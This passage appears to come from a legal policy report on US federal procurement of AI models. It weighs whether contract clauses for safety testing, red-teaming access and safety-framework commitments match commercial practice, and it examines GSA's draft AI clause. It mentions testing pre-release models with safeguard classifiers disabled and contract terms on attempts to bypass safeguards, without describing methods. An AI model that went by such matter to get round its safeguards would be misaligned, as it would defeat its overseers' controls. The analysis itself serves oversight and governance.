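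It is less clear whether customers may publish their results. Database companies have long used DeWitt clauses, which bar customers from publishing benchmark results without the seller's permission. *DeWitt Clause*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes one in Google Cloud's service terms. The clause lets customers run benchmark tests on Cloud Spanner, a database service, but requires Google's written consent to disclose the results. The user who wrote the post was not a lawyer and was asking about databases, not AI models.

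OpenAI's agreement contains no such clause, but it bars either side from making public statements about their relationship without the other's written permission. An agency that published a report on a model might therefore need permission to say that it bought the model from OpenAI. Federal agencies must also answer public requests for government records under the Freedom of Information Act. OpenAI accepts this, provided it has a reasonable chance to object before the agency releases its confidential information.

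### Audits, reports and notice

Developers accept outside audits of their security. OpenAI gives customers the latest independent auditor's report on its security policies and controls once a year, if they request it in writing. Anthropic offers similar documents through an online compliance centre, including SOC 2 Type II reports, in which an accounting firm checks whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. These reports help a customer decide whether to trust a developer with its data, but they do not cover whether a model will help someone make a weapon.

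OpenAI's customers can also audit the company themselves, but only to confirm that it is handling personal data as agreed, and only to the extent that data protection law requires. The customer pays for the audit and may conduct one at most once a year. Where the law permits, OpenAI may provide a summary of its auditor's reports instead.

A right to test for dangerous capabilities differs from the right to audit data handling that business customers already get, and the difference is larger than the one between the two price clauses that GAO found materially different in the Verizon case. An agency could still argue that a safety audit is a small extension of the existing right. That argument has some appeal because the developer is used to letting in an outsider who signs a confidentiality agreement and writes a report.

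The commercial terms fit safety worst on notice of model changes. Under OpenAI's agreement, a customer gets notice when an update "materially reduces the Services functionality", and then has five business days to decide whether to leave. An update that made the model more willing to help with malware would be hard to call a reduction in functionality, so OpenAI would probably not have to notify anyone, though it might well have to if an update made the model refuse more requests.

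The federal version goes further. Under its government addendum, a material reduction in services can't take effect for the government without an authorised representative's prior consent. In theory, a developer could need an agency's approval before urgently tightening its safeguards. GSA presumably wanted to stop sellers from removing features that agencies had paid for.

Google promises not to update its cloud services in ways that materially reduce their functionality, performance, availability or security. It gives 12 months' notice before discontinuing a service without a similar replacement, and before significantly changing a programming interface in a way that breaks customers' software. The interface notice would not cover a new model version that behaves differently but uses the same interface. These promises do not limit changes Google makes to comply with the law or address a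 material security risk.

### Access before general release

Private customers sometimes get a model or feature early. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, cover alpha, preview, early-access and beta services, which OpenAI offers "as-is" and "to allow testing and evaluation". Google Cloud has similar terms for offerings not yet generally available, expressly including models.

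These programmes are the best commercial evidence for access before release, but they give customers few rights. The seller decides what to offer, to whom and when. Google may change, suspend or withdraw an early offering without notice, either side may end the customer's use at any time, and Google's liability cannot exceed $25,000. The usual restrictions on use still apply, so early access does not include permission to attack the safeguards.

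Federal customers may get new features later than other customers. OpenAI warns customers of its government-authorised environment that it may delay or limit new features to meet that environment's requirements.

### Access outside sales contracts

Developers have given governments and selected evaluators much more access than they sell to customers. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that provided for it to have access to major new models before and after public release, for research and testing. The department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

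The US institute and its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, soon used this kind of access to jointly test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 and OpenAI's o1 before its release that December. Both evaluations covered biology, cyber attacks, and software and AI development. The Anthropic evaluation also covered how well the model's safeguards resisted attack.

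The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the British institute had since tested a pre-release model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with the company's cyber classifiers disabled. Classifiers are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for misuse. This is very close to the special access that a demanding testing clause would require, and OpenAI provided it without any such clause in a contract of sale.

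Developers also invite private evaluators. Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deception by AI systems, tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says it offers to compensate its outside assessors with money or by covering the cost of using the models. It says that some decline and that payment does not depend on the results.

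In September 2026 two developers went further and promised to embed third-party evaluators in their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested this step for AI companies, among other proposals, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). An evaluator working inside a company could in principle see models long before release, and records that customers never see. How much evaluators do see will depend on the terms each company agrees with them.

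Neither pledge had changed the terms of sale two months later. Neither Anthropic's main commercial terms, as of 23 November, nor the service terms that OpenAI updated on 13 November gave customers testing access or a right to an evaluator's findings.

### Has voluntary access become an industry practice?

Supporters of a testing clause would point out that leading developers have repeatedly let outsiders test models before release since 2024, and have now promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. On this view, a developer that objected to the clause would be objecting to something it already does. A practice can exist without appearing in a customer's contract. Grocery distributors, for example, have customary ways of dealing with manufacturers that their customers never see.

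The codified exception for in-process inspection gives some support to the view that a testing-access clause matches commercial practice. If outside evaluators routinely test unfinished models, market practice arguably includes testing before delivery, whoever does it. The overhaul text has dropped that exception, but the same reasoning could still support a rewritten inspection paragraph.

The agreements with CAISI and the British institute are with governments, so GAO's reasoning in Red River seems to exclude them, however many there are. Also, nobody pays for a product under them.

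Private evaluators are the stronger evidence because Red River does not exclude them. But when OpenAI pays an evaluator to test a model, OpenAI is the customer and the evaluator is selling a service. This shows how developers buy testing, but not that a buyer of model access also gets to test the model before release. Even an unpaid evaluator takes part because the developer chose it, and the developer can usually choose another next time.

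The developers' own licences are also strong evidence that testing access is not customary. OpenAI's standard business agreement forbids attacks on a model's safeguards, and it would not need to if testers could customarily make them. The special programmes look like exceptions to that ban, which suggests that the ban is the ordinary practice.

The dispute is over whether "commercial practice" means anything that companies in the industry regularly do or the terms on which they trade with buyers. The second meaning fits Part 12 better, because the 1994 rule was meant to bring government purchases closer to private ones. A contracting officer could not infer what private buyers get from how a developer regularly deals with its evaluators. Voluntary access is more useful as evidence that such access is feasible. A developer that has already given outsiders a version without filters will find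 it hard to claim that doing so is impossible or ruinously expensive, and that would help an agency justify a waiver or a deviation.

### Findings for each kind of testing

Pre-award evaluation is customary. Buyers of business software try products before choosing one, and developers offer trial and preview access and expect customers, under their terms, to judge whether the outputs suit them. A solicitation that requested trial accounts and announced the test in advance would require little more than a commercial buyer such as a bank would. If the test included attempts to defeat safeguards, the agency would need the developer's permission, and it is only arguable that such testing is customary.

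Acceptance testing is customary when it checks what the seller has promised. OpenAI warrants that its services will materially conform to their documentation, and Google gives a similar warranty for 60 days. Such a warranty would be of little use to a customer that could not check it. These warranties may not cover a minimum refusal rate, because the seller's documentation may not contain one. Testing against a rate written into the contract is ordinary, but it is only arguable that buyers customarily get sellers to agree to one.

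Whether continued testing is customary commercial practice is arguable, because it includes very different activities. Customers can measure accuracy, speed and ordinary refusals for as long as they have accounts, and little in the published terms prevents it. OpenAI's published terms prohibit attempts to bypass its safeguards, so an agency would have to show that private customers regularly negotiate an exception. Advance notice of changes in a model's safety behaviour is also not proven to be customary, since the published notice terms concern lost functions and broken software.

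Special access is not customary. None of these developers' main business terms gives the buyer a version without safeguards, the model's weights or the records of the developer's safety tests. The case for access before release is slightly stronger. A clause that gave an agency the same previews as other large customers would arguably match commercial practice. A clause that required access to every new model 30 days before release would go well beyond the early-access programmes, in which the seller decides what to offer.

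OpenAI's federal agreement removes one obstacle to early testing. It classes OpenAI's hosted services as "commercial computer software", although it calls related services "commercial services". An agency could use the software label to argue for the looser rule that Part 12 applies to products. But the label does not make early testing customary, and the agreement limits the government to the rights that "all other Customers" have, except where the law prohibits that limit.

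### Market research that could settle the arguable cases

The published terms cannot settle the arguable cases, because any exceptions would be in private contracts. An agency would need to find out what large customers have negotiated on at least four points:

- permission to try to bypass the developer's safeguards, from the customer's own accounts
- a minimum score on a safety test, with a remedy if the model falls below it
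- advance notice of updates that change how the model handles harmful requests
- early access to new models as a right, not as an invitation

The agency should put these questions to buyers as well as developers. Banks, insurers, hospital groups and drug companies are most likely to have such terms, because their regulators expect them to check the systems they rely on. The agency should ask each buyer, "Does your contract permit your staff to try to bypass the developer's safety measures, and may we see the wording?" Answers to a general question such as "Do you test AI models?" would prove almost nothing. The agency should also ask about the size of the purchase, since a term that a developer accepted for 50,000 accounts may not be customary for 400.

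It should ask separately about testing the customer's own application, because someone at a bank might answer yes on that basis alone. Companies that sell red-teaming services would also be useful to ask, because they know whether their clients get the developer's written consent first or just ignore the ban. If clients routinely ignore it, their testing would be poor evidence of what the contracts customarily allow.

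Suppose the agency hears from ten large private customers. If seven provide a contract clause that permits attempts to bypass safeguards, the agency would have a good case that the term is customary for purchases of that size, but not if only one does. If three or four do, the outcome would be hard to predict, and the agency would be safer treating the term as unusual and seeking whatever approval that requires.

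The agency also has to ask the company that can grant the permission. The GSA Schedule version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* is an agreement between Anthropic and the ordering agency, although the order itself is between the agency and Carahsoft. Cloud platforms can work the same way. In March 2024, customers who used Claude through Google's cloud accepted terms directly from Anthropic (2024). Carahsoft or Google could describe what its customers usually sign, but a promise from either that testers may attack Claude's safeguards would not bind Anthropic.

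## Would a safety-framework clause match commercial practice?

The leading developers publish policies on how they manage severe risks, and a developer can do this without giving outsiders access to its models. A safety-framework clause therefore looks easier to defend as customary than a testing-access clause. But Part 12 compares the government with private buyers, and a developer that posts a policy on its website has not promised any buyer that it will follow it.

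### What a framework contains

A safety framework usually identifies capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving serious help to someone building a biological weapon, and sets thresholds for them. It also describes how the developer tests for those capabilities and which safeguards it adds when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic published an early framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish their own. By late 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had frameworks, under various names.

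Some passages in these documents are commitments, such as not releasing a model until certain safeguards are in place, while others describe plans or give recommendations. The developer can generally rewrite any of them. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a "voluntary framework", and the changelog in the July 2026 edition lists nine versions since 2023. Five of them took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, all within the term of a twelve-month subscription that an agency bought that January.

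### Laws that now require frameworks or audits

The largest AI developers can no longer freely choose whether to publish safety frameworks. The companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, review it every year, and publish and explain any material change within 30 days. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or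 serious injury. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it has thresholds similar to California's, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028.

The European Union sets its threshold ten times lower. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must then assess and reduce that risk. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply, though the Act also binds those that don't sign. Under the code's safety chapter, signatories adopt a framework and send it to the EU's AI Office. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the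 code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign when the code came out.

The state laws could still change. As of 29 November 2026, the main federal attempts to override them had come from the executive branch, not from statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would cover developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. As introduced in July, it would stop states from imposing new duties on those developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, released an outline in November that would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Some members of both parties support a mandatory federal framework,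 though Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the timing and scope of any law as uncertain because of divided government.

### Four versions of the clause

The table compares four versions of the clause that an agency could request, from weakest to strongest, with what developers already do and with the standard business terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

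| Version of the clause | What leading developers do | What their standard terms promise customers | Customary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller states that the developer has a published framework | Publish one | Nothing about frameworks, though some offer security reports | Arguable |
| The seller sends the agency changes to the framework and incident reports | Publish the changes; report some incidents to governments | Some notice of lost functions, not of safety changes | Arguable for changes, not shown for incidents |
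| The developer promises to follow the framework | Claim to follow it; California requires the largest to do so | No such promise | Not shown |
| The agency may end the contract if the developer weakens the framework | Revise their frameworks at will | At OpenAI, a way out if an update materially reduces functionality | Not shown |

These judgments are based on published terms. A bank or drug company may have negotiated stronger terms in a private contract, and an agency would have to find that contract.

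### A statement that a framework exists

The weakest version of the clause might read, "The developer of the model has published a written policy for managing severe risks, at the address below." Companies routinely ask software suppliers security questions before buying, and OpenAI and Anthropic give business customers outside auditors' reports on security. Asking about a safety framework is a modest extension of this practice, and the seller can answer with a link.

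A reseller could also sign this version safely, because it would be confirming a public fact about the developer rather than promising how another company will behave. The clause would therefore avoid the defect that led Miller to stop the food purchase.

The clause would give the agency very little, however, because a developer could satisfy it with a two-page document that makes no commitments. If the contracting officer added minimum contents, such as numerical thresholds or a named senior official, the clause would be more useful to the agency, but similar terms would be harder to find in private contracts.

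Requiring the statement for every AI purchase could also exclude some suppliers for no good reason. California's main duties do not reach a small company that sells a specialised model, and that company may have no framework because its model poses no comparable risk. Limiting the requirement to models above a stated amount of training compute would be easier to justify.

### Notice of changes and incidents

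A developer with a public framework could notify an agency of a change by email. Standard terms do not promise this notice, but a developer that has to publish the change anyway would find it hard to object that sending notice is too expensive. An agency could also check the developer's website every month, which would require no clause.

Incident reports are harder to fit within customary commercial practice. SB 53 requires developers to send them to the state, and California exempts them from its public records law, so a customer has no right to see them. An agency that demanded copies would be asking for something developers do not ordinarily give buyers. Section 12.107 also generally bars agencies from requiring technical information that sellers do not customarily give the public, and a report describing how someone defeated a model's safeguards might fall under that rule.

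In private contracts, software companies commonly promise to tell customers about breaches of the customers' own data. A clause requiring notice of incidents that affect the agency's accounts or data would be close to that practice. A clause covering every serious incident at the company, including a test that went wrong on an unreleased model, would go well beyond it. Someone worried about catastrophic risk would want the broader clause, because such an incident could be a warning long before any customer suffers harm.

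### A promise to follow the framework

Anthropic's policy is the best evidence of why a developer might publish a commitment but refuse to put it in a contract. In the first version, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

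In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive explained the change by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company believe it broke its commitments.

The rewrite was partly a retreat, but it also reorganised the commitments Anthropic kept. Version 3.0 sets out a safety roadmap and published risk reports, with sections on redactions and outside reviewers' access. An agency could ask for those published reports without conflicting with section 12.107.

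Suppose an agency had signed a twelve-month contract in January 2026 in which Anthropic promised to follow its policy. If the clause fixed the version in force at award, the pause commitment would have remained binding until January 2027, even after Anthropic abandoned it for everyone else. Since both parties must agree to changes, Anthropic would have had to ask the agency to release it from the commitment, which would have given one customer with 400 accounts a say in whether the company kept training its next model.

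If the clause referred to the policy "as amended", Anthropic could have rewritten its promise in February without asking anyone. The agency could still have treated a failure to follow the current policy as a breach, but it would have had no protection against the most important change.

A developer has sound commercial reasons to refuse the fixed version. Its many customers sign on different dates, so after five revisions in under five months, it could be bound to follow different versions of its policy for different customers. It would also accept liability for broad, sometimes vague language that its staff wrote for the public, not for a court.

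A contract promise that matches California law would add no new work for the largest developers, because the state already requires them to follow their frameworks. This is the agency's best reply, but the promise would change the consequences of not following a framework. Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and the developer may revise its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. A contract would let each customer enforce the same words in its own way, according to its own interpretation. Nothing in the standard terms suggests that private buyers have obtained this right.

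The February rewrite therefore supports both sides of the policy argument, but on custom it supports only the view that a safety-framework clause would depart from commercial practice. A buyer might want a binding promise because the published one lasted only as long as the company wanted it to. But Anthropic treated the commitment as its own to withdraw, as a company would if it did not owe the commitment to its customers.

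### A right to leave if the framework gets weaker

A right to end the contract lets the developer change its safety framework and lets the agency leave if it does. Developers already make promises in a similar form about updates that reduce functionality or security, but not about changes to a safety framework. A developer can remove a commitment about a future model without changing what its current model does or how securely it handles customers' data.

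The exit right would also be worth less to a federal agency than to a bank. Many annual subscriptions hold private customers to the full term, whereas the government can already end a Part 12 contract for convenience. If an agency paid $50 a month for each of 400 accounts, or $240,000 a year, and left after five months, it would owe $100,000 for the service it had received, plus any reasonable charges the seller could show resulted from the termination. The exit right might spare it those charges.

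If the clause treated a weaker framework as a default, the agency could claim more. A replacement that cost $55 an account would add $2,000 a month, or $14,000 over the remaining seven months, and the original seller might have to pay it. Few developers would accept liability for editing a policy, and $14,000 would not deter a developer that had decided to weaken its framework. The clause's effect would come mainly from publicity, or from many agencies leaving at once.

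The drafter would also have to define "weakened". Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped a pause commitment, but Anthropic presented the new version as more transparent. A clause triggered by any "material weakening" would have led the parties to argue over which change mattered more. A list of specific events would work better: the developer withdraws the framework, removes a commitment named in the contract, raises a stated threshold, or ends outside review.

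### Do legal duties create a commercial practice?

The first group of clauses in the 1994 Act consists of those that a law or executive order requires. SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate developers and do not require federal agencies to put anything in their contracts, so a clause based on them falls outside that group and must qualify as commercial practice.

Laws can create customs between buyers and sellers. European data protection law requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to do so under a contract with specified terms. Cloud companies responded with standard data processing addenda, which they now routinely attach to their contracts. OpenAI's customers have a limited right to audit its handling of data under terms of this kind. An agency that asked for the same addendum would be requesting a customary term, even though the custom began as a legal duty.

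California's law requires the developer to publish a safety framework and report to the state, but not to promise its customers anything. The developer can therefore comply without changing its sales terms. Unless customers start asking for more, the law will not make such promises customary in commercial contracts.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to the data protection example in requiring developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build those models into their own AI systems. As this duty becomes routine, an agency that builds an application on a model could plausibly show that buyers in its position customarily receive information on the model's abilities and limits. That would support a documentation clause, but not a promise to follow a safety framework.

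Legal duties to have a safety framework would have helped an agency more under the codified rule than under the overhaul text. A statement that the developer has the framework the law requires is hardly inconsistent with what private buyers do. But to add that statement by tailoring 52.212-4 under the overhaul text, the agency would need evidence that buyers actually ask for it.

### The "other compliances" paragraph

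An agency might not need a new clause if its contract already required the seller to obey these laws. The "other compliances" paragraph in the codified 52.212-4, which SamSearch reprints, contained a similar requirement for the federal, state and local laws that applied to the contractor's performance.

Whether the contract's compliance-with-laws clause reached SB 53 depends on what counts as performance. A developer that sells an agency 400 accounts performs by giving staff access to a working model. California requires large developers to publish a company-wide framework, and that duty would exist even if the agency had bought nothing. The better reading therefore seems to be that failing to publish violates state law but does not breach the federal contract.

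The agency has a stronger case when the duty applies to the product it is buying. SB 53 also requires a developer to publish certain information when it releases a new frontier model. If the developer switched the agency to a new model without publishing that information, the agency could argue that the developer had broken the law in performing the contract. Even then, a contracting officer would be rash to end the contract for cause before the Attorney General had acted.

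On any reading, the paragraph covered only federal, state and local law and bound only the contractor. It therefore did not cover the EU's AI Act or a code that developers sign voluntarily. When an agency buys through a reseller such as Carahsoft, the framework laws apply to the developer, which is not the contractor.

The overhaul text removed the paragraph, and paragraph (q) of 52.212-4 in the Federal Acquisition Regulation now covers only laws unique to government contracts. A developer must still obey California law, but the agency can no longer argue that a violation also breaches the standard terms. Contracts signed on the old clause keep the paragraph until they end or the parties change them. Agencies with their own replacement for 52.212-4 may word the point differently. The Environmental Protection Agency has had one, *1552.312-4 Contract terms and conditions* (2021).

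A clause in the Commerce Department's supplement, *1352.209-73 Compliance with the laws* (2010), also imposes a general duty of this kind, requiring the contractor to comply with all applicable laws that relate to performance under the contract. The instruction for using the clause does not mention commercial purchases, so a cautious contracting officer would check whether the supplement directs its use in them before relying on the overhaul's exception for supplements.

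A contracting officer could probably restore the old paragraph by tailoring 52.212-4, because a promise to obey applicable law is among the most common terms in private contracts. The restored paragraph would have the same weaknesses as the original and would rank lower against the seller's licence than the original did.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that commits the companies to four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length:

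- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

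The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The president signed it, but it is not an executive order requiring agencies to use a clause, so it does not bring a safety-framework clause into the first group under the 1994 Act. Its text leaves open whether the four steps will later become laws or regulations.

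The accord has some appeal as evidence of custom. Six major companies publicly accepted outside assessment and described the controls as critical whether or not the law requires them. A developer that signed would look awkward telling GAO that such controls were foreign to its industry.

But the companies made these commitments alongside the president, not to paying customers. GAO excluded federal contracts from its evidence of commercial practice in Red River, and a political pledge, which is not a contract, should count for less. The accord was also only two months old at the end of November, and agreeing to hire an auditor does not establish a practice of using one. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so companies could honour it in very different ways.

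The accord's signatories differ from the companies that sell AI to agencies. Nvidia, which signed, is known mainly for chips, while Microsoft and Amazon, which sell AI models to agencies through their clouds, did not sign. A contracting officer who treated the accord as the market standard would be relying partly on companies that are not competing for the contract.

The accord could matter more through its audits. Companies that buy cloud services already expect a yearly SOC 2 report on security. If the accord's external audits, or those Illinois will require from 2028, lead to a similar report on safety controls, large customers may start asking for it, and developers may start supplying it under a confidentiality agreement. An agency could then request the report as any other large buyer would. The accord does not require companies to show the findings to customers, so evidence of this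 practice would be a contract, such as a bank's, that requires the developer to hand them over.

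## What does GSA's proposed AI clause show?

In 2026 GSA drafted a clause that would give the government, among many other rights, a standing right to test the commercial AI models it buys. The clause would be 552.239-7001 in the General Services Acquisition Regulation (GSAR), GSA's supplement to the FAR. GSA wrote it mainly to protect government data and keep models politically neutral, not to reduce severe risks. But anyone drafting a testing-access clause would face the same problems with legal authority, the seller's licence and resellers, which GSA has now tried to solve twice.

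### Two drafts and no final clause

GSA published the first draft of the clause on 6 March 2026 as part of a planned update, or "refresh", to its Multiple Award Schedule contracts. It applies a refresh through a mass modification, which asks every contract holder to accept the same changes. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) notes that GSA used this process instead of ordinary rulemaking, which left sellers little time to respond. They had two weeks to comment and, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), would then have had 60 days to accept the modification.

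A seller could refuse the clause, since both parties must agree to changes in a commercial contract, but refusing would be too risky for most. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) explains that GSA's officers often reject requests for exceptions from mass modifications. If a seller has not acted on a mass modification, GSA may also decline to extend its contract or approve changes it wants. GSA once threatened to cut off new orders to sellers that had not accepted certain modifications, including the one on vaccine mandates.

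On 19 March GSA extended industry's deadline to 3 April and took the clause out of that refresh, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). GSA planned to consider the clause for the next refresh, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

GSA published a revised draft in the Federal Register on 17 June, as Notice MVAC-2026-01. It held a listening session on 14 July and took comments until 3 August. The summary in GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) cites the complexity of the issue as the reason for seeking more feedback. It leaves open whether GSA would proceed by deviation, formal rulemaking or both.

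GSA does not seem to have issued a final clause as of early December 2026. PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026), an automated summary that links to notices from the autumn, still lists it as a proposed rule. Neither GAO nor a court seems to have ruled on the clause, so any view of its legality is a prediction.

### What the drafts would require

The March terms below come directly from GSA's draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The June terms come from passages quoted in sellers' comments and from law firms' comparisons.

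| Subject | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any solicitation or contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", which the draft does not define | Solicitations and contracts, expressly including commercial ones, where a large language model will process government data |
| Exceptions | None stated | Models embedded in common commercial products; uses incidental to the main purchase |
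| Government's licence | Irrevocable, for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract | Limited to the purposes and scope of the contract and to commercially available features |
| Government testing | Automated assessments at any time, using the government's own benchmarks | Same right |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours of discovering a confirmed or suspected incident, then daily updates | Same deadlines, for incidents affecting anyone who handles government data |
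| Unbiased-AI duties | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the system complies | The contractor must ensure that the model complies |
| Decommissioning costs | Payable after a termination for cause over the unbiased-AI duties, with no cap | Payable only after written notice and a failure to fix the problem, up to a percentage that the contracting officer fills in |

The trigger in the March draft could have applied to a consultancy whose staff used a chatbot to tidy up a report. The June draft is narrower, but the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (formerly the Coalition for Government Procurement) still thought it too broad. The association argued that "incidental" had no objective test and that contracting officers would include the clause as a precaution.

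#### The licence and the ban on refusals

The March licence would have let agencies use a model for any lawful purpose, which was one of the conditions Anthropic had resisted in its dispute with the Pentagon. It also provided that a model "must not refuse" requests because of the seller's or developer's "discretionary policies". This provision did not require the developer to retrain the model or change its weights.

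In its spring *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, the Coalition for Government Procurement warned that the ban could cover ordinary guardrails, such as refusing to give instructions for weapons. The exception for retraining would have protected refusals that a model learned in training, but perhaps not separate classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs. The largest developers could reasonably have argued that the safeguards listed in their safety frameworks are not discretionary, because California's SB 53 requires them to follow those frameworks. Smaller developers outside the law could not have made that argument.

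GSA withdrew the wide licence in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the new licence covers only what is needed to fulfil the contract. The Coalition's August comments do not mention the ban on refusals, which suggests GSA dropped or softened it.

#### Neutrality and its price

The unbiased-AI duties carry out a July 2025 executive order against buying models with ideological biases. A model must be truthful when users ask for facts, acknowledge uncertainty and act as a neutral, nonpartisan tool. In June, GSA removed a reference to "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma, but it also removed the words "commercial efforts", which made the contractor's duty stricter, at least on paper. The Coalition replied that no current model can guarantee truthful answers.

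The seller's liability for decommissioning costs depends on these duties. Neither draft defines those costs, but they presumably include removing the model from the agency's systems and moving its work elsewhere. Suppose an agency pays $240,000 a year, ends the contract for bias and spends $300,000 replacing the model. Under the March draft, the seller might have owed all $300,000. Under the June draft, if the officer had written 20% into the blank, the seller would owe at most $48,000.

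### Ranking the clause above the seller's licence

Most developers' terms conflict with some part of the clause. Rather than negotiate each licence separately, GSA used the contract's order of precedence to deal with all the conflicts at once. In GSA's version of the standard terms, the schedule of supplies and services ranks above everything else in the contract. Both drafts treat the clause as part of the schedule for ranking purposes, so the clause prevails over the seller's commercial agreement.

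*AI for Government* notes that the March draft would have overridden even terms the government had already accepted. For example, if a developer's licence barred customers from measuring the safety of its model, the clause's right to test would have prevailed and the agency could have run its benchmarks.

It is less certain whether the clause permits attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI's terms for federal buyers forbid bypassing its safety mitigations, while the March draft allows assessments of "safety" without defining them. An agency could argue that testing safety includes trying to bypass safeguards. OpenAI could answer that the two provisions do not conflict, because an agency can measure refusals with plainly worded requests. The clause's high ranking among the contract terms helps the agency only where the clause grants the right, so a drafter who wanted to allow red-teaming would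 need to name it.

The device does not turn the clause into a requirement, because the words "for purposes of the order of precedence" limit its effect to ranking. If it did, the overhaul's bar on added clauses would not apply. It would also be hard to argue that the text is a description of the product, because GSA gave it a clause number and an instruction telling officers when to insert it.

Under the March draft, an agency placing an order could agree with the seller to revise the paragraphs on intellectual property, privacy, data export and model changes, but not those on incident reporting, neutrality or government testing. An agency therefore could not have given up the testing right on its own order for a lower price.

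### What authority did GSA rely on?

GSA switched from the codified FAR to the overhaul text in November 2025, before it published its draft clause. Under 12.205(d)(2) of the overhaul text, GSA's officers can add a clause only with a deviation or an agency supplement that directs its use. In March, Venable reasonably asked what authority GSA had to require departures from commercial practice, particularly in a programme meant for buying on commercial terms, but it cited the waiver requirement in the codified FAR 12.302(c).

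GSA did not cite a waiver, and its March draft mentions no finding about commercial practice. The draft's title includes the label "(GSAR Deviation)", which shows that GSA intended to depart from its own regulations but does not by itself show that it had approved a deviation from the FAR. The June summary lists a deviation as a possible next step but does not explain how the clause would satisfy Part 12.

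The exception for agency supplements may be the better fit. The June instruction tells officers to insert the clause in solicitations and contracts "including those for commercial products and services", words that the March instruction lacked. This wording is very close to what the exception requires. GSA may have added it to meet the exception, or just to answer sellers who were unsure whether the clause covered them.

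GSA can change its supplement quickly. In January 2026 its senior procurement executive approved a set of class deviations rewriting the GSAR (Koses, 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*). GSA's *RGO-2026-01* (2026) shows that they include a new version of Part 539, where the AI clause's instruction would go. GSA could therefore add the clause to its supplement by class deviation and then rely on the supplement to use the clause in commercial contracts.

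A seller might object that a text changed by deviation is not a supplement. GSA could reply that the text is then a deviation, the other way to satisfy 12.205(d)(2). It would still have to show that the approval met FAR Part 1 and did not only authorize a departure from the GSAR. Neither a supplement nor a deviation requires proof that private buyers use similar terms, so Venable's question matters less under the overhaul text than it would have a year earlier.

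GSA's best argument for its proposed AI clause under the 1994 Act rests on the July 2025 executive order, because the Act allows clauses that implement executive orders. The clause's neutrality duties implement that order, and testing for bias is a sensible way to enforce them. GSA has a weaker basis for the clause's other terms. The ban on training models with government data follows M-25-22, which is a White House budget office memo, not an executive order. No one has identified an order that requires sellers to report weaker guardrails.

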